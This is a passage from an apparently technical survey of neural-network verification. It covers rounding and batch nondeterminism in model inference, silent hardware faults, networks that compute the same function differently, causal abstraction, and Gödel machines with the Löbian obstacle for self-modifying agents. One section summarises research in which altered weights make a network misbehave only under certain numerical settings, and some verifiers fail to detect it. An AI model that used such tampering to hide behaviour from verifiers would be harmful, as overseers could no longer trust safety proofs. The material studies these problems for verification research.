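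Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds contain the real-number result whatever order the verifier adds the numbers in. The lower bound also covers every deployed result if the verifier uses the order that produces the lowest one, and the upper bound does if it uses the order that produces the highest. But if the environment allows every order, the interval misses a possible output for some sums and orders. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest, by value or by absolute value, doesn't reliably find the lowest result, and the researchers suspect that finding it is NP-hard. Verifiers that carry formulas from layer to layer have the same weakness, because for a sum of constants their method reduces to interval arithmetic or something very similar.

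The researchers then tested eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, a forerunner of the competition winner α,β-CROWN. Somebody who controls a network's weights can make its behaviour depend on the environment, and the researchers did this to a network that recognises handwritten digits. One version labelled 98.11 per cent of test images correctly at one numerical precision and 0.11 per cent at another, and no verifier detected this. Of three networks that depended on the order of additions, all eight verifiers detected the easiest, four detected the second, and none detected the hardest. That network behaved normally in all eight environments the researchers tried, but a practically sound verifier should still have rejected it, because some permissible order of additions makes it misbehave.

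Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that a proof about a neural network may not hold when the network is deployed. They found that five implementations of the same type of layer in the PyTorch library had different rounding errors. For each implementation, they then searched for images on which the network's output contradicted the result from the verifier MIPVerify.

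### Networks that nobody has tampered with

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how often rounding invalidates proofs about ordinary networks. The test subject was a formally verified certifier that computes in exact fractions. It certifies an image if

```
lead of the chosen label  >  L × ε
```

where L limits how fast the lead can shrink as the image changes. With a lead of 0.8, L = 2 and ε = 0.3, the lead can shrink by at most 0.6, so the image passes with 0.2 to spare. Rounding can make this certificate false only if the errors add up to more than 0.2.

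For three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only when ε was about two millionths or less. At the usual values of ε for these networks, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search of the test images found none. But after Murray altered the weights to exploit rounding, some certificates were false. The altered digit network was almost as accurate as the original, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For a network that classifies colour photographs, at least 370 certificates, or 7.9 per cent, were false.

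A proof over the real numbers is therefore fairly good evidence about a network that its user trained, as long as the proof leaves some slack. It is weaker evidence about a stranger's network, because the certifier can't tell the two cases apart.

Converting a network from one software framework to another, such as from Keras to PyTorch, can cause larger changes than rounding does. Louloudakis (2025), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks Across Different Computational Configurations*, found that image classifiers typically gave the same labels on different GPUs and with different compiler settings, but often gave different ones after conversion. Conversion had introduced faults in the networks' inputs, parameters or structure, and a repair tool fixed 93 per cent of the problem cases. A proof about the original network doesn't cover a faulty conversion, just as a proof about C code doesn't cover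 a compiler's mistakes.

### Different answers to the same prompt

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, scoring every possible token before each choice. At *temperature zero* it always takes the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should produce the same answer. Thinking Machines Lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Feynman's birthplace came next, and it was "Queens, New York" in 992 responses and "New York City" in the other eight.

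The same request can get different answers because a server processes requests in batches, and its software orders the additions differently for different batch sizes. An answer therefore depends on how many other people are using the server, though not on what they ask. The server's output is a fixed function of all the requests it receives, but each user sees only their own. A common explanation was that a GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order, but when the Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical.

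Such small errors change a token only when the top two scores nearly tie. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared 32,640 of a small model's predictions, each made both alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed in 62 cases, all among the 4 per cent of predictions whose top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. A change is rare for any single token, but an answer may contain thousands of tokens, and after one change the model continues from a different text.

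Testing can easily miss the problem. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching had no effect on texts of 512 tokens at any batch size they tried, but with texts of 384 tokens and a batch of eight, it changed the gap between the top two scores in more than half of the predictions.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models at temperature zero in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. For one reasoning model in the 16-bit format BF16, the standard deviation across configurations was about 9 percentage points for accuracy on a mathematics competition and about 9,000 tokens for answer length. A difference that large could make one model look better than another when only the hardware or batch size had changed.

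In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared three generations of Nvidia GPU. Depending on the model and benchmark, the answers to between 31 and 100 per cent of problems differed between at least two of the generations. Part of the reason is that these GPUs multiply matrices in *tensor cores*, whose internal rounding varies between generations. The rounding is also undocumented, so a verifier has no published specification for this part of the chip.

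The researchers also traced one apparent hardware difference to the standard prompt for a Llama model, which includes the current date. When tests ran past midnight, the prompt changed, and GPUs seemed to disagree on up to 37.6 per cent of problems that they would otherwise have answered identically.

### What identical answers cost

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the model's basic operations to be *batch-invariant*, so they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the new operations lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 after some improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 per cent for a later version.

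Making answers reproducible can slow a server more when only a few users need it. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a server handled 11 requests at once, one of which had to be reproducible. The server had to use the slower operations for the whole batch, and its output fell from 931 tokens per second to 415. The paper's own system instead generates tokens the fast way and then recomputes them in groups of a fixed size. If a recomputed token differs, the system goes back to the last one that matched and continues from there. It never had to go back for more than half of the requests. Translation validation for seL4 similarly checks the compiler's output instead of proving the compiler correct.

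Batch invariance makes answers repeatable on one type of chip. To make answers agree between types, Yuan and colleagues proposed LayerCast, which stores weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32. In the comparison by Cooper and colleagues, LayerCast cut disagreements to at most 0.51 per cent of problems. They calculate that each tenfold gain in precision makes changed tokens about ten times rarer, so no finite precision eliminates them.

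Their own system, ReproFuse, avoids tensor cores and makes the order of additions depend only on the sizes of the matrices. In seven test cases, its matrix multiplications gave identical bits on all three GPUs, while LayerCast's never did. ReproFuse was also 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. In the full tests, the GPUs still disagreed on one problem. The researchers traced this to the *attention* step, in which the model combines information from different tokens. ReproFuse doesn't control the order of additions in that step.

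### Chips that silently compute wrong results

GPUs that round differently can all be working as designed. A defective chip, however, may return a result that violates its specification, without crashing or reporting an error. Engineers call this *silent data corruption*.

Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, report that about 5,000 chips per million in Google's data centres have manufacturing defects that factory tests miss, compared with an industry target of 100 to 500. About 1,000 per million silently corrupt data. Among AI chips known to be defective, the median rate during training was 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 45 days. At these rates, a training run on 10,000 chips would include about ten corrupting chips and have a silent error every four or five days.

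These faults are hard to find. On one server platform, testing before deployment caught only 12 per cent of the machines with defective chips. When Google returned suspect chips for analysis, the manufacturers couldn't reproduce the fault in 36 per cent of them, sometimes because the problem lay elsewhere.

*LLM-PRISM* (2026) explains that training can continue from corrupted values and that the effects may build up over billions of updates. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) reports training experiments with injected faults, in which the damage depended on which bit changed and at what stage. A training fault can't invalidate a later proof about the finished network, because the verifier examines the weights that training produced. However, a fault in the chip that runs the finished network can make the network's output violate the proved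 property.

### Exact and approximate remedies

Refinement allows two exact solutions to the rounding problem. The specification can permit the result of every order of additions, so every correctly working device refines it. A safety property proved for all those results then holds on every such device, but bounds on the results are hard to compute. Alternatively, the specification can prescribe one order and permit only one result. This also makes answers reproducible, which the looser specification does not guarantee, because reproducibility is a hyperproperty.

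| Remedy | Relation between the verified network and the running one |
|---|---|
| Integer (fixed-point) arithmetic | Exact, if the verifier examines the integer version |
| One prescribed order of operations | Exact, if the verifier follows that order and the chip rounds as specified |
| Verifying the program that runs the network | Exact for that program, but present tools rarely succeed |
| A proved limit on rounding error | Approximate, within a known tolerance |
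| 32-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic | Approximate, with smaller differences but no proved limit |
| Training that widens the gap between top scores | Approximate, with fewer changed tokens but no guarantee |
| Duplicate chips | None; they detect faults in the hardware |

Jia and Rinard recommend eliminating floating point by using *quantised* networks, whose numbers have only a few bits. If the network calculates entirely in integers, the order of additions doesn't matter, as long as no sum overflows and sticks at the maximum, as could happen on Hoare's small machine. But quantised networks don't always avoid floating point. Cooper and colleagues note that some systems store a language model's weights as 4-bit integers but convert them back to floating point before multiplying. Rounding the weights also produces a new network, so a proof about the original doesn't carry over exactly.

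Existing verification methods can work if the order of arithmetic operations is prescribed. Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds are practically sound if the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules as the device. The user then has to keep the software and hardware fixed, because a new library or chip may change the order.

Verifying the program itself would cover these details. Manino and colleagues gave eight general software verifiers 912 pieces of neural network code in C, the largest with 170,000 parameters. On average the tools gave the right verdict on 11 per cent and a wrong one on 3 per cent, and they couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time. They probably couldn't verify even a small ACAS Xu network, which has several layers.

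Murray takes the approximate route and adds a term to the certifier's condition:

```
lead of the chosen label  >  L × ε  +  limit on rounding error
```

The limit applies to every image within ε, not just the one being certified. The new certifier takes milliseconds per image. It rejects all the false certificates that Murray had found and few others, except on the colour photographs. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but a separate, unverified Python program applies it. The theory also assumes that every operation rounds to the nearest representable number, so it does not automatically cover tensor cores.

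A tolerance works for controllers, as it did for the brake. The proof for the crosswind car requires the network's error to stay below 1.25, so a verifier could prove a limit of 1.2 over the real numbers and leave 0.05 for rounding. Language models have no such margin when two tokens have nearly equal scores. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained a model to widen the gap between its top two scores. The share of answers that changed with batch size fell from 53.8 to 38.1 per cent, but accuracy dropped by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points and near ties still occurred.

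Duplicate chips can reveal silent corruption, as in the later version of VIPER, and a third chip allows a majority vote. Mitra and colleagues consider these methods too demanding in energy, time and chip area for ordinary data centres. Duplication works best when healthy chips agree exactly, because any difference then indicates a fault. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) describes using deterministic execution to compare faulty machines with healthy ones. If rounding can make healthy chips differ, the comparison needs a tolerance, and hardware errors within that tolerance can go unnoticed.

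## Networks that compute the same function differently

Different hardware can make one network compute slightly different functions. Conversely, networks with different weights can compute exactly the same function. The simplest examples come from rewriting the toy network that computes the absolute value of x:

```
original          y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)
nodes swapped     y = ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x)
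node rescaled     y = ½ ReLU(2x) + ReLU(−x)
```

Swapping two hidden nodes, together with their weights, only changes the order of a sum, and a layer of 50 nodes has about 3 × 10⁶⁴ orderings. Doubling the weights into a ReLU node doubles its output, because ReLU(2z) = 2 ReLU(z), and halving the weights out of the node cancels the change. Any other positive factor works too, if the outgoing weights are divided by it. On a real chip, reordering can change the rounding, but doubling and halving normally can't, because binary arithmetic multiplies by two exactly.

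Nobody would say that these three networks work in different ways. Other networks agree on every answer and do.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add whole numbers modulo 59, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 59. Telling the time uses addition modulo 12, since three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock. The networks they studied most closely represent each number as a point on a circle, or on several circles at once. With 12 numbers instead of 59, neighbouring points are 30 degrees apart:

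```
10  →  300°  →  (cos 300°, sin 300°)  =  (0.50, −0.87)
 3  →   90°  →  (cos 90°,  sin 90°)   =  (0, 1)
```

In the *clock* algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found in similar networks, the network adds the two angles. It has only the coordinates to work with, so it multiplies them according to the school formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum:

```
cosine of the sum     0.50 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1   =  0.87
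sine of the sum      −0.87 × 0 + 0.50 × 1      =  0.50
```

The point (0.87, 0.50) lies at 30 degrees, so the answer is 1.

In the *pizza* algorithm, the network averages the two points instead. The result is (0.25, 0.07), which lies inside the circle at an angle of 15 degrees. Every pair of numbers whose sum is 1 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, either at 15 degrees or on the opposite side at 195. Doubling either angle gives 30 degrees, because a full turn makes no difference. The network can double an angle t approximately by using absolute values:

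```
|cos t| − |sin t|  ≈  cos 2t

first coordinate      |0.25| − |0.07|              =  0.18
second coordinate     from a similar expression    =  0.09
```

The point (0.18, 0.09) lies at about 27 degrees, and the nearest number is again 1. The lines through the centre divide the circle into slices, hence the name.

Unlike the clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm has trouble with pairs of numbers that lie opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs have midpoints close to the centre, where the slices are hard to tell apart. The networks compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders.

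Which algorithm a network learns depends largely on its design. Two ReLU nodes are enough to compute an absolute value, whereas the clock algorithm needs multiplication, which the attention step can supply. Zhong and colleagues got a pizza network when they held the attention constant and a clock network when they used ordinary attention. The transition between the two was fairly sharp, and wider networks needed more attention to learn the clock algorithm. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks used circles, and the researchers left the others largely unexplained.

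### How the researchers told them apart

Both networks added correctly, so the answers alone could not separate them. But a network chooses its answer by scoring every candidate c, and the two algorithms imply different scores. If w is the angle that one step in the numbers covers on the circle, then:

```
clock    score of c  =                     cos(w(a + b − c))
pizza    score of c  =  |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))
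```

In the pizza formula, the score of the correct answer depends on the difference between a and b. Zhong and colleagues divided how much that score varied among pairs with the same difference by how much it varied across all pairs. The ratio was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network.

The two algorithms also differ in how the scores respond to a small movement of each input point. The pizza algorithm uses only the average of the two points, so moving either one has the same effect. In the clock algorithm, the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is. The calculated similarity between the two effects was 0.99 in the pizza network and 0.33 in the clock network.

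Finally, they removed all but one circle. The pizza network's accuracy fell to 33 per cent overall and to zero for certain differences between a and b, as expected from the problem with opposite numbers. The clock network's accuracy did not depend on this difference. For each isolated circle in the pizza network, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in scores and the clock formula about 75 per cent.

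The two networks therefore compute the same function only for an observer who sees the chosen answer and not the 59 scores behind it.

### When one system is a copy of another

Angius and Primiero, in *The Logic of Identity and Copy for Computational Artefacts*, propose a formal test of sameness. They represent each system's specification as a finite set of labelled states with moves between them, much like the diagrams of the drinks machines, and compare the two specifications.

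| Relation | Condition | Logical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Bisimulation between a system's states and themselves | Symmetric and transitive |
| Exact copy | Bisimulation between two systems | Symmetric and transitive |
| Inexact copy | The copy simulates the original and may do more | Transitive but not symmetric |
| Approximate copy | The two systems share some behaviours | Symmetric but not transitive |

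Angius and Primiero call an inexact copy a refinement, although a refinement in the usual sense adds no behaviours. An inexact copy might add a bad one, and they explain in *Copying safety and liveness properties of computational artefacts* that only exact copies are certain to preserve guarantees that something bad never happens or that something good eventually does.

Applying this to a neural network requires first deciding what its states are. A network that adds two numbers goes from input to answer in one pass, and the values in between are real numbers with no obvious division into states. If the labels show only inputs and answers, the clock and pizza networks are exact copies. Angius and Primiero would probably accept this, because they treat a Pascal program and a C program for the same calculation as copies.

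If the labels show only a network's answers, bisimulation adds nothing to a comparison of those answers, because a network with a fixed order of arithmetic is deterministic. If the labels show every internal number, a network is no longer an exact copy after even one node is rescaled. A useful comparison needs labels between these extremes, such as "the sum is 1", and a way to decide which internal numbers to label.

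### Interventions on internal parts

*Causal abstraction* makes that decision by experiment: one changes the internal numbers and checks whether the network responds as the proposed algorithm would. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give the condition in general form. Let L be the network and H the algorithm. The map τ translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. For every intervention i that ω covers,

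```
τ(result of L under i)  =  result of H under ω(i)
```

This is Hoare's square for data representations, with interventions in place of operations. If interventions may set only the inputs and τ depends only on the answer, the condition reduces to agreement on answers. A stricter version, *constructive abstraction*, also requires each variable of the algorithm to have its own group of nodes, though some nodes may belong to no group. Geiger and colleagues point out that abstract interpretation, an established method of program analysis, is a special case.

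For the addition networks, let the algorithm compute S as a + b modulo 12 and then output S. Let τ read S from the two coordinates that a network computes just before it scores the candidates. An *interchange intervention* tests this as follows:

```
1. Run the network on 4 + 5 and save the two coordinates.
2. Run it on 10 + 3, but overwrite its two coordinates
   with the saved ones before it scores the candidates.
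3. In the algorithm, setting S to 9 changes the output from 1 to 9.
   The network should therefore answer 9.
```

The clock and the pizza both pass, so both implement this coarse algorithm. Only the clock implements a more detailed algorithm that includes the multiplication of coordinates. If we replace the first input point with the sum of the two points, (0.50, 0.13), and the second with (0, 0), the average is still (0.25, 0.07), so the pizza algorithm still gives 1. The clock algorithm multiplies everything by zero, so every candidate scores 0. No pair of ordinary inputs produces these points, so no test of the answers could have revealed the difference.

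Researchers can also look for a description that fits both networks but is more specific than "add the numbers". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that the clock and the pizza are both implementations of one algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem implies, for example, that the remainders on division by 3 and by 4 together determine any whole number below 12. In the networks, each group of nodes responds to numbers at roughly regular intervals, such as every fourth number, and the groups together identify the answer.

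### Many algorithms for one network

Causal abstraction would be less informative if incompatible algorithms passed its tests on the same network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed that they can. They trained tiny networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A circuit can compute XOR in several ways, including these:

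```
(a or b)  and not  (a and b)
(a and not b)  or  (b and not a)
```

The researchers searched a network with two hidden layers of three nodes for every part that computed XOR perfectly by itself. They found 85, and could read each as a circuit of logic gates in 536 consistent ways on average. They then searched the network for places where each of two candidate algorithms might be implemented. They found 159 placements that passed every interchange intervention, including some for each algorithm. When they increased the size of the hidden layers from two nodes to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000.

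These totals count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations, so they overstate the number of different algorithms. The totals also fell when a network had to learn up to four functions at once, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause. But none of the networks had exactly one circuit explanation, and preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the choice to one.

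A second objection concerns the map τ. Researchers often expect a variable to be spread over many nodes. They therefore transform a layer's numbers with an invertible map, exchange some of the transformed numbers, and transform the result back. They usually choose a linear map, such as a rotation, but the definition doesn't require one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any invertible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, for interventions that swap in values from other inputs. Their theorem assumes that:

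- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- the numbers in each layer are different for every input;
- each layer has some setting that leads to each possible answer;
- the network has enough nodes, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, the map itself can then recover the input from a layer, compute the algorithm's variable from it, and, after an exchange, produce a setting that leads to the required answer.

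Such maps have also been found in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear maps on language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with a phrase like "Kristi gave it to". The models could not do this task, but with the map in place their answers matched the algorithm's in 100 per cent of the interventions.

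The map was doing the computation, as it does when two unconnected wires are read as an AND gate. Unlike Putnam's map for the rock, these maps also give the right result under interventions, so Chalmers's requirement that a map hold in other circumstances isn't enough if the map can be arbitrarily complicated.

The ambiguity between AND and OR also arises here. Méloux and colleagues left out readings that differed only by exchanging 0 and 1, to avoid trivial duplicates. Doherty argues in *Computational Individuation* that philosophers who define computation by structure alone can't dismiss this ambiguity so easily, because doing so would imply that there is only one binary digit.

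One safeguard is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues think this may be appropriate if there is independent reason to believe that the network stores the relevant information linearly. In their tests, linear maps followed a language model's real progress during training more closely than nonlinear ones did, but they acknowledge having no formal argument for preferring linear maps. Another safeguard is to test the map on new material. When the test sentences contained names absent from the map's training data, the match with the algorithm was poor. Testing on new material resembles the rule that one must write down an encoding before testing a rock, and it seems the more reliable safeguard because it doesn't depend on a guess about how networks store information.

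Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation has to be unique. It could be enough for an explanation to predict the network's behaviour and help people control it. They suggest stricter criteria for those who want uniqueness, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify whatever it leaves out.

Verification does not require a system to have only one correct description. The C code of seL4 refines both the executable specification and the abstract one, and each is useful for different proofs. Similarly, a verifier can use any explanation of a network that leads to a valid proof about its outputs, even if other explanations would work equally well.

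### What equal outputs leave open

If two networks give the same answer to every possible input, a proof about one network's answers also covers the other's. The addition networks accept only 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs, so one can check this by running them all. Most networks have too many possible inputs for that, and agreement on the tested inputs doesn't guarantee agreement on the rest. Knowing a network's structure helps a tester decide which inputs to try first. In a pizza network, one would start with nearly opposite pairs, where the scores tend to be low and leave less room for rounding errors. But cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, no efficient procedure can detect certain differences between models.

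Just as processors with equal results can leak different secrets, networks with equal outputs can respond differently to further training. Rescaling a single ReLU node is enough to show this. Suppose the input is 1, the output is 1 and the target is 0. One ordinary training step changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, here with a step size of 0.1:

```
                   weights before     weights after     new output
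                   in      out        in      out
1 × ReLU(1x)       1       1          0.90    0.90      0.81
½ × ReLU(2x)       2       0.5        1.95    0.30      0.585
```

After the training step, the two networks no longer compute the same function. Networks that differ only by swapped nodes would still match, because the change to a node's weights doesn't depend on its position. The clock and pizza networks respond differently to small movements of the same input points, so the same training example will generally change them in different ways. A proof that two such networks are equivalent therefore generally stops applying once they are trained further, even on identical data.

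### Shorter proofs from better explanations

Structure also affects how long a proof has to be. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. They inspected the weights and found that the networks give about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one, then copy the number that receives the most attention.

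They used this explanation to design 102 kinds of proof, all with the same form:

```
for every network M of this design,    C(M)  ≤  accuracy of M
```

C is a program that computes a number from the network's weights. People prove the inequality once, and running C on a particular network then gives a guaranteed lower bound on that network's accuracy. The amount of computation C performs serves as a measure of the proof's length.

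The brute-force version of C runs the network on all 64⁴ lists, about 16.8 million. Because attention takes a weighted average, a shorter version can check only simplified lists, which keep the largest and last numbers and contain at most one other value. Roughly, if the network is right about all of these, it is also right about lists that mix several other values. A still shorter version treats all sufficiently small numbers together, because they receive little attention, and assumes the worst about their effect.

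| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Every list | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.9 per cent |
| Simplified lists | about 2²⁵ | 95.3 per cent |
| Small numbers treated together | about 2²¹ | 70.2 per cent |

The proof with simplified lists needs about four million times less computation than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs generally required more understanding of the network. Among proofs that relied on the simple attention pattern, the guarantee was better for networks that followed the pattern more closely.

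This gives a way to score an explanation even if it isn't unique. The inequality holds for every network of the design, so a poor explanation can only weaken the guarantee, not make it false. Hidden computation in the map would give no advantage, because C has to carry out any computation that the proof uses. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a test for mechanistic explanations from any source, and cites later work on the method by Wu and colleagues in 2024 and Jaburi and colleagues in 2025.

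The main obstacle is the part of a network that no one can explain, because a proof has to assume that this part does as much harm as possible. When Gross and colleagues separately approximated each of the matrices that determine attention, the individual errors were small. But the proof had to allow for the worst way of combining them, so its bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error and guaranteed essentially nothing. Interval bounds on the toy network were too loose for a similar reason. Gross and colleagues studied networks with a single attention layer and no ReLU nodes. They suspect that in larger networks there is often no short explanation for why small errors don't build up, and suggest that future work might have to replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

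## Gödel machines and systems that rewrite themselves

Further training can invalidate a proof about a neural network, because the proof concerns the old weights. A program that rewrites its own code has this problem at every rewrite. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Schmidhuber proposed a machine that would prove a theorem before each change to itself. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how statements of arithmetic can refer to themselves.

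### The Gödel machine

The machine interacts with its surroundings for one lifetime of discrete time steps. Its initial software has two parts. One is a problem solver, such as a learning program that controls a robot. The other is a proof searcher, which meanwhile looks for worthwhile ways to rewrite the software, including the proof searcher itself.

The proof searcher reasons from axioms stored in the machine's memory:

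| Axioms about | What they state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the machine's state | The instruction pointer rises by one unless there is a jump or an overflow |
| Initial state | Which software is in memory at the start | Bits 7 to 9 are 010 |
| Environment | What the designers know about how the surroundings respond | The next input depends only on the current one and the machine's output |
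| Rewards and costs | What each event is worth | The total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain input is 11 |
| Utility | What the machine should maximise | The expected total reward from now until the end of its life |

The axioms also include standard arithmetic and probability theory. The software can contain a complete description of itself without circularity, just as a program can print its own text.

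Suppose the searcher has written a candidate program, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*, that would rewrite some of the software. The machine runs it only after proving the *target theorem*, where u is the utility and t is a moment slightly in the future:

```
u(start switchprog at time t)  >  u(keep the present software at time t)
```

The searcher can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, which add an axiom, apply a rule of inference or record what is in memory. A bad search method can therefore waste time but can't produce an invalid proof, as is also true of proof search built on HOL's small core.

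The right-hand side of the target theorem, the value of keeping the present software, includes the reward from any better rewrite the machine would find by continuing its search. Suppose the machine has a million steps left and earns one unit of reward every 100 steps, so that it would earn 10,000 without any rewrite. A candidate rewrite takes 1,000 steps to install and then earns one unit every 50 steps, for a total of 19,980. If the search would find, after 20,000 steps, a rewrite that earns one unit every 10 steps, then keeping the present software is worth about 98,000. The target theorem is then false for a candidate that deletes the proof searcher. It may still be true for a candidate that keeps the searcher, because the machine could still make the better rewrite later.

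Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem states that if the machine has proved the target theorem, starting the rewrite now is worth more than waiting for any alternative the searcher would produce later. In this sense, the machine can't make a rewrite whose small gain blocks a larger one.

"Optimal" here means less than the word suggests, because the comparison covers only rewrites that this searcher would find and uses the given utility function. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite anything. Schmidhuber assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they need to be true, because consistent axioms can still imply falsehoods. If a hardware axiom misdescribes the chip, the machine can prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. Fetzer's objection to program verification therefore applies here too.

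### Why the full design has stayed on paper

The initial proof searcher tries every possible proof-generating program, giving more time to shorter ones. Schmidhuber proves that its running time grows no faster than that of the best such program, apart from a constant factor. But if the programs use ten kinds of instruction and the best one has 20 instructions, that factor is about 10²⁰. At a billion steps per second, the search could take more than 3,000 years even if that program needed only one step. The machine could replace its searcher with a faster one, but only after proving that the change is useful.

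Writing the axioms is at least as hard. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. A new testing tool might seem likely to help such an agent, but its actual effect depends on the model's training and the agent's tasks. No one has axioms from which to derive that effect. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difficulty to the need for an adequate model of a complex learning system and a proof about that system. Schmidhuber's axioms can include probabilities, so uncertainty alone is not the obstacle.

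A Gödel machine also has limits that no amount of computing power can remove. Gödel proved that any consistent theory of arithmetic with a checkable list of axioms leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine has to ignore any improvement whose value can't be proved from its axioms, even if the improvement would work. Schmidhuber replies that humans can't do much about such improvements either, but people do adopt changes without proof because they have tried them and seen them work.

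Recent work on Gödel machines has extended the theory or dropped the proof requirement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that an abstract self-improving program is equivalent to a Gödel machine and inherits its optimality theorem, but the program takes the axioms and utility function as given. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no feasible implementation had been found until powerful language-model agents arrived. The systems it describes, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, do not require proofs.

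### Löb's theorem

A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 reveals a further difficulty, which arises when the new version will also act on proofs. Let T be a theory that includes basic arithmetic, and write □φ for "T proves φ". Löb's theorem is:

```
if  T proves (□φ → φ),  then  T proves φ
```

One might expect T to prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" for every φ, since that merely expresses confidence in T. Löb's theorem implies that T can prove this only for statements that it proves anyway. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency:

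```
Suppose T proves (□φ → φ).
1. Add the axiom "not φ" to T. The new theory proves "not □φ".
2. If T doesn't prove φ, the new theory is consistent, because
   a contradiction derived from "not φ" would be a proof of φ.
3. So the new theory proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the new theory is therefore inconsistent.
5. So "not φ" contradicts T, which means that T proves φ.
```

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what this means for self-modifying agents in 2013. Suppose agent A takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. A is considering whether to build a faster successor, B, that follows the same rule. A can't predict what B will do, since B is useful precisely because it will find actions that A would miss. A therefore needs a general argument:

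```
1. B takes an action b only if T proves "b is safe".     from B's code
2. If T proves "b is safe", then b is safe.              needed for every b
3. So everything B does is safe.
```

A can prove line 1 by reading B's program. Line 2 has the form □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, T can prove it for a particular action only if T already proves that action safe. If T proved line 2 for every action, it would prove every action safe, including those it can also prove unsafe, so T would be inconsistent. A therefore can't approve B, even though B follows the same rule as A. This is called the *Löbian obstacle*.

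A could still check each of B's proofs as it arrives, but then B could do nothing without A's approval, and A would have to keep running forever.

### Ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered a descending series of theories. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let each later theory add trust in the one before:

```
T₁  =  T₀ plus "if T₀ proves φ, then φ", for every φ
T₂  =  T₁ plus "if T₁ proves φ, then φ", for every φ
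T₃  =  T₂ plus "if T₂ proves φ, then φ", for every φ
```

An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, and so on. Each successor reasons in a weaker theory than its predecessor, and the series ends after three rewrites. Starting with a higher-numbered theory allows more rewrites, but the series still ends.

Logicians use the same descent to check proof assistants. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, describe John Harrison's work on HOL Light, a relative of HOL. Harrison proved HOL Light's ordinary logic consistent by using a version with an extra axiom, and he used the ordinary logic to prove the consistency of a version with one axiom removed.

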